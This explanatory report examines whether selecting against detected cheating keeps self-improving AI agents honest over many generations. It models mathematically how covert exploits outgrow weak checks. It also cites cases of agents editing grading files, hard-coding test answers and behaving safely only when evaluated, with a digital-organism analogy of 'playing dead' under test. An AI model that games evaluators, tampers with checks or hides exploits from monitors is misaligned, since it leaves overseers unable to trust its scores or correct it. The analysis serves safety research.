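# Whether Safety Pressures Survive the Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving AI Agents

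## How evolutionary self-improvement works and where safety can be selected for

Evolutionary self-improvement builds AI systems by trial and error over many generations. A controlling program makes an altered copy of an AI agent, scores the copy on a set of tasks, and makes further altered copies from the ones it keeps. An agent here is a language model (a neural network that produces text, including program code) plus a harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code that let the model act, for instance by editing files and running commands.

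Several research groups now use the method to improve coding agents, and mathematicians have used a related system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to find new constructions. A known weakness is that selection favours whatever scores well, and some candidates score well by cheating the tests. Developers can penalize or exclude the cheats they catch, but nobody has settled whether doing so produces agents that stay honest over many generations or mostly favours cheating that the tests don't detect.

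### Variation, selection and inheritance

In biology, offspring differ slightly from their parents, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their ancestors. Together, this variation, selection and inheritance change a population without anyone planning it. They can also act on programs and AI agents. Each animal, program or agent being evolved is called a candidate, and its fitness is the score or rule that decides how many descendants it leaves. In nature the environment sets fitness, but in AI an engineer sets it by writing an evaluator, which is the tests, code or judge that produces the score. The engineer can therefore try to select for safety.

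In AlphaEvolve, a language model creates variation by rewriting some of the better programs in a population, and a fixed piece of code runs each new program and scores it (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). The high-scoring programs become the material for the next generation.

An ordinary safety failure becomes an evolutionary one when it is inherited. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the trick once and retains nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score, and applies it again in later work. If developers then train a model on that work, the model may learn the trick too.

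### One round, step by step

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with fairly typical rounds, which extends an earlier coding-agent system, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Each round starts with an archive of earlier candidates. The controller randomly draws a parent from the archive, with a probability that rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has. The parent's language model then reads the parent's code and past test results and rewrites part of the code to produce a child. The evaluator runs the child on some tasks (in the coding experiments, ten at first and fifty more if the child does well enough). The controller stores the child with its score, and later rounds can draw it as a parent.

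Systems differ in what they store. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's program database ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. The simplest rule keeps one agent at a time. As *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the proposed agent replaces the current one only if the proposal passes.

The mutations are written by a language model, and a model that can read test results can also work out how the test operates, so it may find a way to cheat much sooner than random changes would. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, with 100 search steps in each run, and traced every winning program back to its origin. The typical lineage (a program and its chain of ancestors) was only six steps long on mathematical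 tasks and four on programming-contest tasks. Most of the search went into branches that did not lead to the winning program. In a lineage this short, one wrongly accepted cheat could shape every program descended from it.

Almost any part of an agent can change, and Zhou and colleagues sort the parts by depth. Memory, skills, tools and the context that the model receives are nearest the surface, where a person can often inspect and undo an edit. The harness and the division of work among several agents are deeper, and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are deepest. Deeper changes affect more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse. In the hyperagents of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the procedure that proposes improvements is also part of the editable program. Gong and colleagues point out that a revised procedure that skips security checks can affect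 many later updates, whereas an unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it.

AlphaEvolve mostly evolves programs that solve a task, so Zhou and colleagues don't count it as a self-evolving agent. It is still good evidence of how selection acts on cheating, though it is less informative about agents that alter their own successors.

### What open-endedness adds

Plain hill-climbing keeps one candidate and accepts only changes that raise its score. Georgiev and colleagues use the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of length four. The score is the number of links minus a penalty for forbidden shapes. The search starts from a random network, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. It stops when no small change helps, and the resulting network may be far from the best one.

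Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and varied candidates without a fixed end point, usually by storing earlier agents in an archive. A mediocre agent stays available in case one of its features becomes useful later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested removing the archive, so that each new agent replaced the last. On predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, the median test score was 0.710 with the archive and 0.0 without it. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, it was 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it. Each figure comes from five runs, and the runs without an archive varied widely, but both differences were statistically significant.

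These systems are only partly open-ended, since their tasks and selection rules stay fixed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that systems in the wider field can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

An archive can preserve a sound early version to fall back on, but it can also preserve an unsafe one that becomes a parent many rounds later. Deleted code can also return. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code added during search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. They weren't studying cheating, but their finding is a reason to doubt that bad code will stay removed.

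### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the evaluator without doing what its designer wanted to measure. Suppose a task asks for a program that finds the nth prime number, and the tests check only n = 5, 10 and 20. A program could pass every test by looking up the answers in a small table (11, 29, 71) instead of computing primes, but it could not find the sixth prime.

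*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, gives agents a folder containing the visible test cases and the script that runs them, and agents can edit both. An agent can copy the expected answers into its program, submit a program that looks them up in the test file, or edit the script so that everything passes. The benchmark also withholds 30% of the cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. These are held-out tests, which play no part in selection and are never shown to the evolving system. A program that only stores memorized answers will usually fail them.

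Before a penalty for cheating can apply, someone has to define cheating and distinguish it from failing. The judge model's instructions in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) exclude code that is merely wrong or incomplete. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not count an agent as cheating if it only reads the tests.

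Reward hacks can be subtle. Georgiev and colleagues encountered one kind when a checker tested a condition only at selected points, although it had to hold everywhere. A user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) saw AlphaEvolve define its own list type and change the meaning of "length". The AlphaEvolve team had a second AI agent review each experiment for known loopholes before it began, but reward hacks still commonly emerged during the runs.

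An exploit's detection rate is the probability that the checks catch it when a candidate uses it. An exploit is overt if the checks usually catch it and covert if they usually miss it. Missing an exploit matters more under evolution because, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns, a cheating candidate with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread the exploit through the population.

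### Where safety pressure can act

A safety pressure is any selection rule that gives unsafe or cheating candidates fewer descendants. The mildest form is a penalty, which lowers the score of a candidate caught breaking a rule. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes one from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights toward higher reward. Some models were shuffling a sample answer file and submitting it as their solution, so the developers had a judge model inspect the code before it ran and gave flagged code a reward of −0.5. In an evolving population, a penalized candidate may still have some descendants, particularly where every archived agent keeps some chance of selection, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

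Rejection removes that chance. In *Effective Harness Engineering*, a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation, and the system drops flagged candidates from the pool of parents. But rejection doesn't determine what should run when nothing passes. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this question on small programs that decide whether a user may take an action. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the checks. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one running each time, while restoring the original, correct program fixed all 14 cases.

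Repair changes a rule-breaking candidate so that it complies. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolve harnesses for writing secure code and include a step dedicated to finding mechanisms tailored to particular test tasks and replacing them with general ones. They credit this step for the absence of such hard-coding in their runs. The success of a repair also depends on which version of the program is edited. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared two starting points for the same 42 failed programs. After six generations, 14 were still unsafe when the language model edited the failed version, compared with one when it edited the original.

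Safety can also be a separate objective. When selection uses a single average, a gain in function can offset a loss in security. If an agent scores 0.8 for function and 0.5 for security, and its child scores 0.9 and 0.45, the average rises from 0.65 to 0.675 and the less secure child ranks higher. Harmony Harness compares agents by their largest weighted shortfall from the best value seen so far on each objective. If both best values are 0.9 and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall grows from 0.4 to 0.45, so the child ranks lower. Harmony Harness also uses other weightings in parallel, some of which penalize weak security less.

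Evolutionary search can score a group of agents rather than a single agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. A designer could score a clade's safety the same way. Group selection goes further by keeping or discarding each group as a whole.

All of these rules depend on an evaluator that the agents cannot edit. *Evo-Bench* (2026) keeps its scoring code outside the area where the evolving system can write. When Yu and colleagues deliberately removed their own protections, the agent directly targeted the grading file, and the run reported 100% on every measure. Locking the evaluator is not enough, however. With the protections back in place, they let the model that proposes changes read the grader's raw output, and accepted any child whose functional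 score did not fall. The search reached a perfect score for function and security on 30 tasks where the original harness had scored 46.7 on the two combined, but the code was not secure.

### What it means for safety to last

The question is whether any of these pressures produces behaviour that carries over to held-out tests, lasts over many generations, and persists after the checks change or stop.

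Passing the tests used in selection is weak evidence even of the first. *SpecBench* (2026) tracked the gap between coding agents' results on validation and held-out tests, and found that longer search did not reliably close it and that the worst gaps often grew. A good final agent also does not show that earlier generations were safe. In one of the authorization experiments, every lineage edited by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a correct program, although unsafe programs had run along the way.

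Programs that pass every test can become unsafe when the rules change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had language models make authorization programs more efficient, under full testing, and then introduced a rule that made permission depend on something the programs had not previously needed to check. Under the new rule, 22 of the 24 programs optimized by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe, while the unoptimized originals all stayed correct. The optimized programs had dropped work that no test required, and nothing here suggests deception. In a further 48 evolutionary histories, selecting programs by their old scores kept unsafe ones in 22, although the archive in each of those cases also held a correct one. Rescoring the archives under the new rule removed every unsafe choice on the original tests, though separately built tests still exposed a few.

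Stopping the safety checks is a harder test. Good behaviour may fade if it lasted only because selection kept removing agents without it.

To follow safety across versions, Gong and colleagues propose a simple difference:

Δr = r(next version; J\*, E\*) − r(current version; J\*, E\*)

Here r is the measured risk of one kind of harm, such as the share of tasks on which an agent bypasses a permission check. J\* is a fixed reference evaluator, and E\* is a fixed test environment. If the share goes from 4% to 7%, Δr is three percentage points. Fixing the evaluator matters because a stricter one would raise the measured risk even if the agent had not changed. Their paper, from September 2026, is a conceptual survey with no new experiments, so it has no results from using the measure.

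It also proposes testing whether selection itself favours risk by comparing the average risk of the proposed candidates with that of the selected ones. For example, if two equally weighted proposals take harmful actions at rates of 0.10 and 0.30, their mean is 0.20, and a rule that always picks the second raises average risk by 0.10. To calculate this, developers would need to keep and test the candidates they reject.

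The fixed reference also misses some failures. Suppose one version cheats on 10% of tasks with an exploit that the reference catches 90% of the time, and the next cheats equally often with an exploit that it catches 10% of the time. Measured risk drops from 9% to 1% even though the rate of cheating hasn't changed. Gong and colleagues recommend searching for new kinds of failure alongside the fixed tests, and rescoring saved versions whenever the evaluator changes.

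## What theory predicts when detected cheating is punished

Selection acts on the measured score, regardless of what the developer intended it to represent. A blind spot in the evaluator therefore influences every later generation.

Goodhart's law holds that optimizing a stand-in for a goal tends to produce results nobody wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) attributes the idea to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law doesn't specify how quickly such results will appear or how good the checks must be to prevent them, but a developer can work out both using some fairly simple mathematics from evolutionary biology, given a few assumptions.

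### Selection and transmission

The basic rule is the replicator update, which gives the share of each type of candidate in the next generation:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Suppose half of a population of agents has fitness 1.2 and the other half has fitness 0.8. The mean is 1, so the shares in the next generation are 60% and 40%. Honesty affects these shares only if it changes fitness.

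The update assumes that children are the same as their parents. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price derived, drops that assumption:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, such as the share of tasks on which an agent respects a permission check, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. The relative fitness w is an agent's fitness divided by the mean. The first term, the covariance between fitness and the trait, measures selection and is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term measures transmission. Δz is the change in the trait from parent to children, and E averages this over all parents, giving more weight to those with more descendants. If a trait is either present or absent and never changes between parent and child, only the first term remains, as *The Price equation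 program* (2018) shows for the replicator case.

The two terms can conflict. Suppose the agents with fitness 1.2 respect the permission check on 90% of tasks, and those with fitness 0.8 respect it on 50%, so the average is 70%. Selection alone would raise the average to 74%, because the safer agents would then make up 60% of the population. But suppose the agents also edit their own code, and each child respects the check on six percentage points fewer tasks than its parent did. The average then falls to 68%, even though the safer agents had 1.5 times as many descendants as the others.

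GPT-5.6 Sol made edits of this kind to the authorization programs in the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Selection can offset such losses only while agents differ in how often they respect the check. If every agent respects it on 90% of tasks, the covariance is zero, but the loss from editing is still six points. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the usual outcome as a balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission. Rejection can also help with the transmission term. The average in that term weights parents by their number of descendants, so a rejected agent's bad edits contribute nothing to it.

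Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that the Price equation is an identity and makes no forecast by itself. To get a prediction from it, someone has to measure or assume how safety differs between parents and children. Because the equation makes no assumptions of its own, it is also very general. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a model's weights, from it.

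Biologists can usually assume that mutations are small and random. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead models programs that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Even fitness need not rise in this model, because each program in a chain could design a slightly worse successor. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which keeps its parent's fitness and only ever copies itself. An archive that never deletes an agent has a similar effect.

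However, the theorem's guarantee covers fitness, which isn't the same as safety. If the agents with the highest reachable fitness cheat without being detected, the population converges on them. Harris's model also leaves out agents that adapt their designs to what humans or other agents do, so it can't represent an agent that learns how its reviewers work.

### A worked example with rejection

Suppose a population has three types of agent, and children always have their parent's type. Honest agents have fitness 1. The second type uses an exploit that adds 0.5 to its score, but the checks catch it 90% of the time. The third type uses an exploit that adds only 0.3, but the checks catch it 10% of the time. The system rejects every agent it catches, so an agent's expected fitness is its score multiplied by its chance of escaping detection.

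| Type of agent | Gain from cheating | Detection rate | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | none | none | 1 |
| Overt cheat | 0.5 | 90% | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 |
| Covert cheat | 0.3 | 10% | 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 |

Overt cheating quickly becomes rare. If a tenth of the agents start out as overt cheats and the rest are honest, the cheats fall to about 0.25% of the population after two generations. A developer who counts flagged agents would conclude that the checks had worked.

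Covert cheats grow by 17% per generation relative to honest agents. If they start at 1 in 10,000, they are only about 1.1% of the population after 30 generations. They overtake the honest agents at generation 59, when their relative growth (1.17^59) first exceeds the 9,999 honest agents per cheat at the start. By generation 88 they are about 99% of the population.

Punishment only partly caused this. Without checks, the covert exploit would have had a fitness of 1.3, so the checks slowed it down. But they also removed the overt exploit, which would otherwise have beaten the covert one with a fitness of 1.5. If no covert exploit had been available, the same checks would have left an honest population. The checks therefore determine which type wins, and the population ends up honest only if every exploit within reach has a fitness below 1.

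### How much the checks must catch

An exploit with gain g and detection rate d spreads when (1 − d)(1 + g) is greater than 1. To stop it, the detection rate must exceed:

g ÷ (1 + g)

For the covert exploit, this threshold is 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%. An exploit that doubles an agent's score requires detection above 50%, and one that multiplies it by ten requires detection above 90%.

The gain from cheating is relative to what honest agents score, so harder tasks need better checks. Suppose fitness is proportional to the score and a cheating agent can always score 1.0. If honest agents score 0.8, the gain is 0.25 and any detection rate above 20% is enough. If they score 0.2, the gain is 4 and the checks must catch more than 80% of cheating.

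A harsher punishment can't make up for poor detection. If the system halved the fitness of caught cheats instead of rejecting them, the covert type would have a fitness of about 1.24. Rejection lowers this to 1.17, and a harsher punishment can't lower it further, because an agent can't lose more than all its descendants. Selection has no equivalent of the fines in criminal law or the negative rewards in reinforcement learning, which can be many times larger than the gain from cheating. A developer could discard the caught agent's siblings and parent, but that helps only if they share the exploit, in which case it is a way of detecting more cheats.

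Additional checks can help a lot if they fail independently. Three checks that each catch 10% of covert cheats leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, undetected. The exploit's fitness is then 0.729 × 1.3, or about 0.95, and it slowly dies out. Two such checks would not be enough. But if all three catch the same 10% of cheats, the fitness stays at 1.17. Three copies of one judge model, given the same instructions, might easily overlap almost this much.

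False alarms weaken the result further because they reduce the fitness of honest agents. If the checks wrongly reject a fraction a of honest agents, the required detection rate rises to (g + a) ÷ (1 + g). With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the required rate for the covert exploit is about 31%. If the checks catch 10% of covert cheats but also reject 10% of honest agents, they give honesty no advantage, and the exploit overtakes in 36 generations, compared with 59 without false alarms.

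This also limits what a developer can achieve by stacking weak checks. If each of the three independent checks rejects 5% of honest agents, about 86% of them pass all three. That is below the covert type's fitness of 0.95, so the exploit still spreads. Each check would have to reject fewer than about 1.8% of honest agents for the three together to stop the exploit from spreading.

All these figures assume that an agent's number of descendants is proportional to its fitness and that the checks run in every generation. Many systems select much more strongly. A hill-climbing system that keeps only the best agent could adopt an exploit as soon as one cheating child passes the checks. Even if the checks catch an overt exploit 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of 22 children trying it gets through is about 90%, assuming independent verdicts. Unless the system checks its current agent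 again, the error can go uncorrected indefinitely.

Current searches are also short. The winning lineages that Pelleriti and colleagues traced were typically four to six steps long, and after six generations the covert type in the example would still be below 0.03% of the population. The more realistic danger in such systems is that an agent finds an exploit early and the system then strongly favours it, rather than a slow build-up from 1 in 10,000.

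### Whether agents can find and keep a covert exploit

The example puts the covert exploit in the population from the start, but in practice some agent has to find it first. If that agent has a fitness of 1.17 and the number of children varies at random around that average (following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts), its lineage dies out about 72% of the time. After ten separate discoveries, though, the chance that at least one lineage survives is about 96%, so whether the exploit takes hold depends heavily on how often new agents find it.

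*SpecBench* suggests that coding agents find such exploits without much difficulty. Its visible tests cover software features one at a time, and its held-out tests combine the same features. Every leading agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests, depending on the search method. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorized test inputs. The gap between the two scores overstates deliberate cheating, because it can also come from poor engineering, such as features that work separately but fail together. This distinction matters less for selection, since the visible tests reward both cheating and poor engineering.

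Frequent rediscovery can also keep a losing exploit in circulation. With three independent checks and no false alarms, the covert exploit has a fitness of about 0.95 and should disappear if no agent rediscovers it. But if 1% of honest agents' children rediscover it in each generation, and no cheat's child loses it, the population settles at about 19% covert cheats among newly produced agents. That share is the rediscovery rate divided by the exploit's fitness disadvantage (0.01 ÷ 0.052). A detection rate above the threshold stops an exploit from taking over, but the rate must be well above the threshold to keep the exploit rare.

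Self-editing can also work against exploits. An exploit that depends on one exact detail of the test script may stop working when a child rewrites the surrounding code. If more than about 15% of a covert cheat's children lose the exploit this way, the cheat's effective fitness drops below 1. Harris describes the biological version, "survival of the flattest", in which a type with high fitness loses to a less fit one because too many of the fitter type's offspring mutate into something worse. By this reasoning, the exploits to worry about are those that survive such rewrites, such as ones that rely on a general tendency of the judge model.

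### Whether honesty costs more than concealment

An exploit spreads only if cheating and hiding it is easier than doing the task properly. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, argues that evolution has a structural advantage over evaluation. Openly unsafe agents fail the checks, and truly safe agents lose some performance to their precautions. Agents that are safe only during evaluation avoid both problems, so they often have the highest fitness. Evaluation must also work for every possible input, while deception only needs to succeed on the inputs that the evaluation uses.

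This leaves out the extra work that deception requires. An agent that behaves well only under evaluation has to recognize when it is being evaluated, which may reduce its score. In the example, the covert exploit stops spreading if hiding it uses up more than about 0.19 of the 0.3 gain. Whether hiding it reduces the score that much will vary between tasks, and a language model may lose very little by using a lookup table that is long but easy to generate.

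Honest work gets easier as models improve, and a model that can get a perfect score by building the real system has nothing to gain by cheating. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, though even the strongest still had one. But the gaps grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the pattern still fits the threshold formula, in which agents gain most from cheating where honest agents do badly.

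Harris shows that evolution selects for both real ability and deception if deceiving human evaluators adds to an agent's fitness. He suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. That would remove the benefit of persuading a person, but it would not by itself prevent cheating, since agents exploited the automated tests in SpecBench.

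### Whether the checks improve too

A detection rate of 10% can still be useful if developers learn from what they catch. In a population of 10,000, the worked example has about 110 covert cheats at generation 30, and the checks would flag about 11 of them. If a developer studied one and patched the evaluator to catch the exploit more than 23% of the time, the exploit would start to decline long before it took over. This is perhaps the best reason for optimism about imperfect checks, but someone has to investigate the flagged cases instead of just discarding them. This approach also fails for any exploit that the checks never detect, and each successful patch leaves the population with the exploits it doesn't cover.

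Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, tested the effect of improving checks on simulated populations of models. Each model held a set of "beliefs", each with a test signal that affected the model's score and a true value that did not. A belief counted as deceptive if it raised the score but had a negative true value. By Eicher's formula, about 10% of beliefs are deceptive at the start when the correlation between signal and value is 0.8. Even at that correlation, the deceptive beliefs that became permanent varied from run to run.

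In more complex versions, Eicher compared several changes with a baseline. Letting the evaluator get better at telling good beliefs from bad reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also reduced test scores, so a developer who watched only the scores might have thought the change had made things worse. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value when used alone. Combining both changes with mutation gave the best result. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points, true value rose, and scores didn't change significantly.

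The simulation supports the idea that evaluators need to keep changing, but it can't show that real evaluators will keep up, because Eicher programmed the evaluator to improve and gave the beliefs no means of inferring how it worked. He also didn't test the three changes in pairs, so the result doesn't show whether all three were necessary.

Evaluators can also get worse. Gong and colleagues warn that if developers revise an evaluator using the outputs it selected earlier, they may reinforce its blind spots. The revised evaluator's standard for good work would then be based partly on outputs that fooled the earlier version.

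More computing power won't correct a fixed error in the evaluator. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses agents that generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation when the evaluator is correct, but when it is wrong, the agents converge faster on the wrong behaviour while their measured score keeps improving.

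Lo and Zhao's model has two actions, and only one succeeds in each generation. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing an action equals that action's chance of success. Suppose one action succeeds 70% of the time, but the evaluator assumes 50%. A lineage that follows the evaluator will move towards an even split. By their formula, its growth per generation will then be about 8% lower than it could be, however many variants the agents try. In their model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the evaluator's error, though perhaps slowly. An AI system evolved entirely on a benchmark may not undergo selection on real outcomes.

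### Whether a score can be impossible to hack

All of this would matter less if developers could write a score that never rewards the wrong thing, and Skalse and colleagues studied when that is possible. They compare a true reward, meaning what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the system optimizes. The pair is hackable if the proxy ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. Otherwise, improving the proxy score can never reduce the true one.

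They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is never worse for the owner than a set with a lower one.

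That result no longer holds if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. For example, a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time cleans 1.5 rooms on average and has a proxy score of 0.5. A policy that cleans only the attic cleans one room and has a proxy score of 1. The second policy is worse but scores higher on the proxy, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

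Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small adjustment of action probabilities around some policy, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. The same holds if the system is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. For a finite set of policies, however, they prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if at least two of the policies lead to different behaviour.

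Even if evolving programs belong to the finite case, since there are only so many programs of a given length, a proof that a good proxy exists doesn't help anyone find it. To verify that a proxy never reverses the true ranking, a developer would need to know the true ranking of all the programs, including ones that no agent has written yet. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

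A hackable score also doesn't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition counts a score as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies, even if no search would find them, and Skalse and colleagues say this is arguably too strict. They cite earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimizing flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem gives a reason to expect that some exploit exists, but whether it spreads depends on its gain, its detection rate and how easily agents find it.

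*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy makes its true reward lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards rule out hacking in this sense. But this definition can be too lenient for evolving agents. Suppose the original agent really solves 20% of its tasks, and a descendant really solves 50% but cheats to score 90%. The definition doesn't count the descendant as reward hacking because it solves more tasks than the original, even though it cheated on many of them and its own descendants may inherit the cheating.

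### Weeds that came to resemble rice

Weeds that resemble crops are a natural example of covert types spreading under inspection. In the 1930s the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that some weeds had evolved this resemblance because people removed the ones that stood out. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry. It can happen without intention on either side, as long as the weeds vary in appearance and someone pulls up the ones they recognize.

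Ye, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*, studied barnyard grass, a weed of rice paddies, from China's Yangtze River basin. They compared the appearance and genomes of 328 plants, according to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019). Ordinary barnyard grass sprawls and often has red or purple stem bases. The plants that mimic rice grow upright with green stem bases, and as seedlings they are hard to tell from the crop.

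Ye and colleagues estimate that the mimics split from the ordinary form about 1,000 years ago. The mimics' reduced genetic diversity indicates that they descend from a small group of ancestors. The team also found signs of selection in parts of the genome containing 87 genes that probably affect plant shape, including one that controls how widely the stems spread. This is strong evidence that selection changed the plants' shape. Nobody recorded which plants farmers pulled up, so the role of weeding is inferred from what changed and when. The estimated date coincides with the Song Dynasty, when rice growing expanded in the region and weeding may have become more intensive.

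In the worked example, each exploit has a fixed detection rate, but the detection rate of the weeds in the paddies evolved. Every small change that made a weed harder to recognize could give it more descendants, so mimicry didn't have to appear in one step. An exploit could become covert in the same gradual way if an agent's children vary in how often the checks catch them.

The mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice-growing region of the United States, although ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed in the country. Kenneth Olsen, one of the study's co-authors, speculates in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* that mechanized farming is the reason, because nobody there weeds by eye. That would match the example, in which the overt type wins when there are no checks and the covert type wins when checks are weak. But the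 two regions differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't establish that weeding is the cause.

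## Digital organisms that adapted to the test meant to restrain them

Digital evolution is the study of evolution in populations of computer programs. The computer can record every mutation and every death, whereas nobody recorded which weeds the rice farmers pulled up. Much of this research uses a platform called Avida, and many of the experiments come from Charles Ofria's Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University.

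An organism in Avida is a list of simple instructions, often around a hundred, that runs on its own simulated processor. Some of the instructions copy the list, one instruction at a time, to make a new organism. Mutations are errors that sometimes occur during copying. The population usually has a fixed size, such as 3,600 organisms, and each new organism overwrites an existing one. Organisms that copy themselves faster therefore gradually fill the population.

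Avida gives organisms binary numbers and rewards certain logic operations on them with extra processor time, which lets the organisms run faster. One of the more complex operations is EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they match, so that 0101 and 0011 give 1001. An experimenter can also punish an operation by taking processor time away. An organism's fitness is how fast it replicates, and there is no separate score.

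### A test that deleted faster replicators

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts by researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one account, Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can do well under those conditions by copying itself faster or by having a genome in which most mutations do little damage. He wanted to isolate the second effect, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving.

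Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment. If the mutant replicated faster there than its parent, the system rejected and deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population. The detection rate should have been close to 100%, because the test directly measured the faster replication that Ofria wanted to prevent.

Replication rates stayed flat at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that his test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they appeared not to replicate at all in the test, while in the main population they kept replicating faster. In an earlier account in Discover (2005), Ofria summed up their behaviour as "Let's play dead" and said that they stopped processing numbers during the test, which would also have made them look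 slow.

Blind mutation can produce organisms that evade the test without any plan to do so. Suppose a mutation makes an organism stop when it encounters the test's numbers. The mutation does almost no harm in the main population, where those numbers rarely turn up. The organism also passes the test, because a stopped organism is no faster than its parent. The test then can't detect any later mutation that speeds up the same lineage. The organisms may have evolved to evade the test in some other way, but in either case the detection rate for these lineages fell from nearly 100% to about zero without anyone changing the test.

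Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main population, so that organisms could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms now randomized whether they performed the tasks that speed up replication. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test without performing it, and could then benefit from the task in the main population.

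Whether a 50% detection rate is enough depends on the gain, as the threshold formula in the theory section implies. Suppose a task makes an organism replicate five times as fast. The test eliminates any organism that always performs the task, while an organism that never performs it has a fitness of 1. An organism that performs it half the time replicates three times as fast on average, so its fitness is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 even if the system tests every newborn. If the task adds only 20% to the replication rate, the same strategy has a fitness of 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 and dies out.

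But Ofria's system tested only mutants. An unmutated child of a survivor faced no further test, so a lineage might have to pass the test by chance only once to spread even a small improvement. A self-improving system that never rechecks the agents in its archive has the same weakness.

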